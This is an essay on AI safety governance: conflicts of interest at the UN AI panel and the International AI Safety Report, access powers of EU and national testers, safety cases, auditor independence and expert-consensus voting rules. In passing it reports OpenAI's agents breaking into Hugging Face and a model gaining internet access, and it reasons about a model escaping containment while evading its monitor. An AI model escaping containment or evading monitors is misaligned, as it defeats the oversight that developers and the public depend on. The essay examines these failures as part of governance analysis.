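The disclosure rule became stricter, but possibly narrower, during the negotiations. A draft by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. The final terms require them to disclose conflicts when they apply and for as long as they serve, but omit those three adjectives, so the duty may no longer cover conflicts that are only perceived. The terms also contain no rule on publishing the disclosures or on when a member must step aside. Members promise not to take instructions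 from any government or other source, but that promise does not settle whether a research director at Meta should help to draft a passage about Meta's models.

A few days after the UN Scientific Panel on AI released its first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the panel for disclosing too little about its funding and its members' interests. The panel had named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It had not published the amounts, any conditions attached to the money, or the members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They want published declarations, a standing conflicts-of-interest committee with recusal rules, and pooled funding, so that no single government's money pays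 for a particular piece of work. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

The terms are vague partly because governments could not agree on more, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run, and richer countries firmly opposed this. When the General Assembly appointed the experts, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving one Russia had nominated, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported.

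Unlike the IPCC, the panel can publish without anyone's approval, because the UN does not review its findings. Delegations therefore cannot weaken its wording, as Saudi Arabia and Kuwait tried to do at the IPCC's Madrid meeting, but they also cannot stop it from publishing an overconfident claim.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The panel describes the text as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point, but it does not define how broad that consensus must be. If it used the same words about the safety of a system, readers could not tell whether 39 members agreed or 25. Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel warns about developers testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers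 and groups close to them.

So far the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has not been reassuring. In July it found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and described the institutions for independent risk assessment as embryonic. In September it published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, summarised in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. This is the right way to handle missing evidence, and it counts against the idea that a few company employees would make the panel complacent. However, the break-in was already public and the facts were hard to soften, so a developer's request for clearance would be a more demanding test.

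The UN has a second AI body that is easy to confuse with the panel. The UN and its telecommunications agency set up the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, co-chairs it. Its members include the head of Amazon and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, according to Common Dreams. If this commission declared AI safe, the statement would also carry the UN's name, but executives with a direct stake would have helped to write it.

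### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 people write it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writers have full discretion over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who give technical feedback but do not approve the text.

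Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, commented as reviewers on a draft of the 2026 edition. None of the writers lists a large developer as an employer. This arrangement is similar to the rule at the World Health Organization's cancer agency, where industry can share knowledge but cannot vote. However, the list of writers gives only current employers, so it would not show whether someone recently worked for a developer or still holds shares in one. Publishing the companies' comments with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does with its review comments, would let outsiders see what changes the companies requested.

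The British government owns the report's copyright, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute that Bengio founded. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members. The panel cites the report as evidence. Because of these ties, if both groups judged a system safe, their agreement would be weaker evidence than two independent judgments.

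### European and national testers

Neither body can make a company hand over anything, but the European Union can. Article 68 of its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts selected by the European Commission. The experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems, and their declarations of interests are public. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, they can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can then demand access to the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

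Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models themselves. Their governments fund them and employ the testers, so a developer cannot choose lenient ones. But the institutes mostly rely on voluntary agreements to see a model before its release, and a developer could offer less time, a less complete version or no access at all. An institute that expects to need access to next year's model also has a reason to word this year's findings gently, though this does not show that any institute has done so.

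OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that test models before release. The value of this proposal depends on whether developers would have to cooperate, because if access stayed voluntary, a larger institute would still see only what developers chose to show it.

| Body | Who pays | Who chooses the experts | Who controls access to systems | Who can block publication |
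|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Voluntary donors, so far three governments and one private fund | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Developers; the panel reviews existing research | Nobody outside the panel |
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the British government | Governments nominate advisers, but do not control the writing | Developers; the writers review existing research | Nobody outside the writing team, under its stated rules |
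| EU scientific panel | The EU | The European Commission | The Commission can demand access | Alerts go to the Commission, not directly to the public |
| National testing institutes | Their governments | Their governments | Developers, by agreement | The government, and the developer where an agreement allows it |

The two bodies with the most freedom to publish have the least access, while the institutes that test unreleased systems depend on the companies' goodwill to do so. The EU's arrangement comes closest to combining access with independence, but it would work only if the Commission were willing to use its powers against companies whose products European businesses rely on.

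### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers divide a main claim, such as "this training run cannot cause serious harm outside the company", into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. A reader can then find any claim that lacks support, which is hard to do with a list of test scores. In the nuclear industry, the operator usually writes the case and a public regulator decides whether to accept it.

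In September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds unfamiliar complexity.

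OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes changes the company had made. At the time of publication, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually try to find holes in the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release.

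These are practical measures, and outsiders could check some of them. A safety case also needs an argument about how the measures work together. Suppose that a model escapes its containment in one run out of 100, and that the monitor, tested separately, misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, an unnoticed escape happens in one run out of 1,000. But a model clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to avoid the monitor. If the monitor misses nine out of ten real escapes, an unnoticed escape happens in nine runs out of 1,000. Accurate tests of each safeguard alone could therefore support a figure nine times too low. The UN panel raises the same difficulty when it asks whether safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

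The developer knows the system best and has to write most of the safety case, but it is a poor judge of that case because rejecting it would delay its product. OpenAI adopted its reviews voluntarily and does not need an American regulator to accept its safety case before training continues. A company can also write a persuasive case by deciding first that the system is safe and then collecting support. An outside judge can counter this by asking for the strongest evidence against each claim, but needs enough access to know what that evidence might be.

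### Who pays the auditor

Developers have begun to admit outside assessors. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Cooling-off periods are useful because assessors who hope to work for the company soon have a reason to judge it leniently. But OpenAI chose the assessors and wrote the protocols, so the company determines how independent they are, as Anthropic does through its right to veto METR's review.

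The usual commercial arrangement, in which a company hires and pays its own auditor, is weaker still. Even if the auditor is honest and competent, the company can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Over time lenient auditors get more work, which is a form of industrial selection.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the way auditors are hired and paid can matter. Factories there had hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. Auditors for these factories were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because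 several rules changed at once, the pooled payment may account for only part of the improvement. Factory emissions are also much easier to measure than whether an AI model will misbehave, and checking an AI auditor's work would take more expertise.

A public agency could organise AI audits in a similar way. Each developer would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to the computing power it uses, and the agency would assign and pay the auditors. Developers could then no longer choose who audited them. Taxes could fund the audits instead, though legislators who disliked the findings could then cut the budget. Either way, the agency would need competent auditors, and there are currently few.

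*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators to achieve results that the government sets, such as a maximum accident rate. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to invent better methods. Governments would audit them and could withdraw their licences. The proposal addresses the difficulty legislatures have in turning general aims into technical requirements. But developers would choose and pay their regulator, so competition could reward the most lenient one unless the government could detect leniency before an accident exposed it. For rare catastrophes, there may be no accident rate to inspect until a catastrophe has happened.

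Clark co-founded Anthropic, and the company has since proposed weaker rules. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the law would override some state laws. The Next Web reported that, after safety advocates objected, Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

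A licensing office for AI evaluators could take years to set up, exclude small non-profit groups that cannot manage the paperwork, and come under the influence of the AI companies. The best-known evaluators built their reputations without a licence. But reputation protects only readers who know which evaluators deserve it. If anyone may call themselves an evaluator, and the developer chooses which one to hire, the law could require an outside evaluation and still not ensure a critical one. A public register that lists evaluators' clients, their income from each and their past findings would be a lighter rule than licensing and might be enough.

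There is also a reasonable argument for the court requirement. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used an export-control order to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, then reversed the decision after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues call this reckless and discretionary. A company that has been through this will understandably want a judge involved. But a standard of *imminent* catastrophe puts the whole burden of proof on the government, while the company holds most of the evidence. Under that standard, a developer would benefit from doubt about harm much as the oil companies did. A legislature could keep the judge and lower the standard, for example by letting the government suspend a model for 30 days on reasonable suspicion and requiring stronger proof for a longer suspension.

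### Registration, disclosure and legal protection

An audit covers one company at one point in time. Other remedies would change what everyone has to publish, and each addresses a different way of distorting the evidence.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registering evaluations in advance | A developer publishes only its lucky results | Trial runs that the developer does in private first |
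| A duty to report all results | A developer withholds bad results | Studies that it avoids doing |
| Legal protection for outside testers | Companies threaten researchers or cut off their access | Systems that are not yet public |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Secrecy agreements keep staff silent | Harms that nobody inside has looked for |
| Audited disclosure of ties | Readers cannot allow for a researcher's interests | The bias itself |
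| Tests by bodies with no stake | Company-funded researchers favour methods that seldom find problems | Nothing in principle, but they need money and access |

Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose several safeguards for social media and other information technologies. In 2023, Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure against hate speech that failed. The company may have succeeded the first time, or it may have tried ten measures and reported one. They suggest a law that would make companies release internal research after a fixed period, though they admit it might lead companies to do less research. A milder alternative would require companies to disclose only which experiments they run. Readers could still allow for unpublished results, as in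 the example of the 20 batches of tests.

They also want journals to stop exempting companies from ethical review. University researchers normally need a review board's approval for experiments on people, but journals have often waived this requirement for company studies, including experiments intended to change users' emotions or voting. If companies had to seek approval for each experiment, the applications would also show how many experiments went unpublished.

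Outside testers need protection because companies can make their work risky. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe legal threats from Facebook against a New York University project that collected data on political advertisements. X told some researchers to delete the data they had gathered or pay $42,000 a month. AI testers face a similar problem because they often have to try to provoke a dangerous behaviour to find it, and a company's terms of use may forbid such attempts. A law could protect testers who act in good faith and report what they find to the developer before publishing it. It would have to define good faith carefully, since a criminal trying to get around an AI system's safeguards could also claim to be testing them.

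Disclosure of ties works only if somebody checks it. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who have received funding or fellowships from the company, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta funding. The gap does not measure how many authors failed to disclose, because one figure is a count of people and the other is a count of publications. Some authors declared the funding and then stated that they had no competing interests, which suggests confusion more than concealment. The proposed remedies are audits of past papers, a shared database of interests for journals, and penalties such as retracting a paper or dropping a reviewer.

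Tests by bodies with no stake in the results would address the widest range of failures, but they are expensive. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while the US government spent $267 million on misinformation research during the four years of the Biden administration. Only a small part of Meta's budget goes to studying the company's effects on people, but 1% of that budget would exceed the government's four-year total. For access to sensitive data, Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure rooms like those used for census records, where researchers can analyse data but not take copies. An independent board would decide who gets in. Developers could give outside testers access to unreleased models in the same way, so that in arrangements like OpenAI's the company would no longer choose the assessor.

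Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that some of the usual open-science rules can favour the companies. A company can analyse its data in private and register the study only after seeing that the result suits it. Some journals promise to publish a registered study whatever it finds, so the company is guaranteed publication of a result it already knows. Independent researchers often have to reanalyse old data, and some advocates consider registration inappropriate for such work. The terms of access may also forbid them to share the data. Their samples are smaller because they have to recruit and pay participants, while a platform can experiment on millions of users without asking them.

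A checklist that rewarded registration, open data, large samples and controlled experiments would therefore rank many company studies above independent ones. The same could happen with AI, because a developer can run a million registered tests on an unreleased model, while a university team may be able to run only a few thousand on the public version. A government that weighed evidence by these standards could end up relying on the developer's evidence because the developer had restricted everyone else's access. Registration should therefore be strictest for those who control the data, and outsiders should supervise it from before the first test.

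### Who counts in a consensus

Even with good evidence, somebody has to decide whether the experts agree. A legislature that adopted the *Statement on Superintelligence*'s test of "broad scientific consensus" would first have to define the question the experts are answering. "Is it safe?" is too vague, because one expert may accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster that another finds unacceptable. A better question would specify a probability, a period and a kind of harm, such as "Is the chance of losing control of the system within ten years below one in 10,000?" Experts could then disagree about the evidence without also disagreeing about what "safe" means.

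Choosing the experts is harder. A list based only on publications would include many people with company ties, as the counts for social media research suggest, but excluding everyone with a tie would remove most of those who have worked on the largest systems. Company researchers are often paid partly in shares, and a former employee may still hold shares worth far more than an annual salary. If OpenAI and Anthropic list on the stock market, ordinary pension funds will own small stakes in them too. A workable rule would ignore holdings through a broad fund and treat a large personal holding like employment, even if the person has left the company.

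Counting company staff separately would avoid some of these difficulties. Suppose a law requires 80% agreement and 200 experts vote. Of the 120 who work for developers, 95% think the system is safe, as do 60% of the other 80. That makes 162 out of 200, or 81%, so the system passes. If developers employed only half of the experts and the views in each group stayed the same, agreement would be 77.5% and the system would fail. The companies' hiring could therefore change the result without any new evidence about the system.

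A law could instead require 80% in each group. The system in the example would fail, because only 60% of the independent experts are convinced. Staff may be more confident because they have seen better evidence, in which case the developer could show it to the independent experts and ask them to vote again. If they stay at 60% after seeing everything, something other than better evidence probably explains the staff's confidence. Separate counts would also help when employees are more worried than outsiders, but only if the ballot is secret, since an employee who publicly votes against the company's product risks their career.

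The threshold determines which kind of manipulation is easier. Suppose 95% of honest experts would call a safe system safe, and 50% would call a doubtful system safe. Suppose also that some panel members ignore the evidence and vote as a bloc. The table shows how large the bloc has to be to change the result.

| Agreement required | Share of the panel needed to block the safe system | Share needed to approve the doubtful system |
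|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 30% | 33% |
| 80% | 16% | 60% |
| 90% | 5% | 80% |

With a 90% rule, a developer would have to control four-fifths of the panel to get the doubtful system approved, but an opponent could keep the safe one banned by controlling just over a twentieth. Anyone who thinks a wrong approval could be irreversible will accept that imbalance. But banning a safe system does harm if that system would have cured diseases or prevented accidents. The figures also assume that honest experts can recognise a safe system. If the evidence is so poor that only 85% of them do, a 90% rule would keep the ban in place even without a bloc.

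Several groups could want to block a sound finding that an AI system is safe. A developer whose own system is years from ready gains if a ban holds back its rival. A company that sells older, permitted AI may not want competition from a better system. Some campaigners may sincerely believe that no evidence could be enough, and a few organisations might lose donors if the danger passed. Any of them could use the methods of the fossil-fuel groups, such as promoting a handful of dissenters, demanding one more study or attacking the lead author's integrity. They could also cite only the failures from testing, since even a very safe system will fail occasionally in a million runs.

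Conflict-of-interest rules should therefore apply to both sides. An employee of a rival developer has a stake in the verdict, and so does an expert paid by an organisation that campaigns for the ban. Both could give evidence without voting. A strong opinion is different from a stake, and a panel that excluded everyone who had publicly worried about AI or welcomed it would lose many of the people who have thought about it most.

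The panel could also ask every member who votes no to publish a reason and name the evidence that would change the vote. Members' names could stay confidential to protect employees. The published reasons would help distinguish honest sceptics from people who only want delay. Tucker and colleagues similarly urge the UN panel to publish competing views and the basis for each. A legislature might also let an objection lapse after a year if no new evidence supported it. That would make obstruction harder, but it would be safe only if the objectors had full access to the system. Otherwise, a developer could withhold evidence until a sound objection expired.
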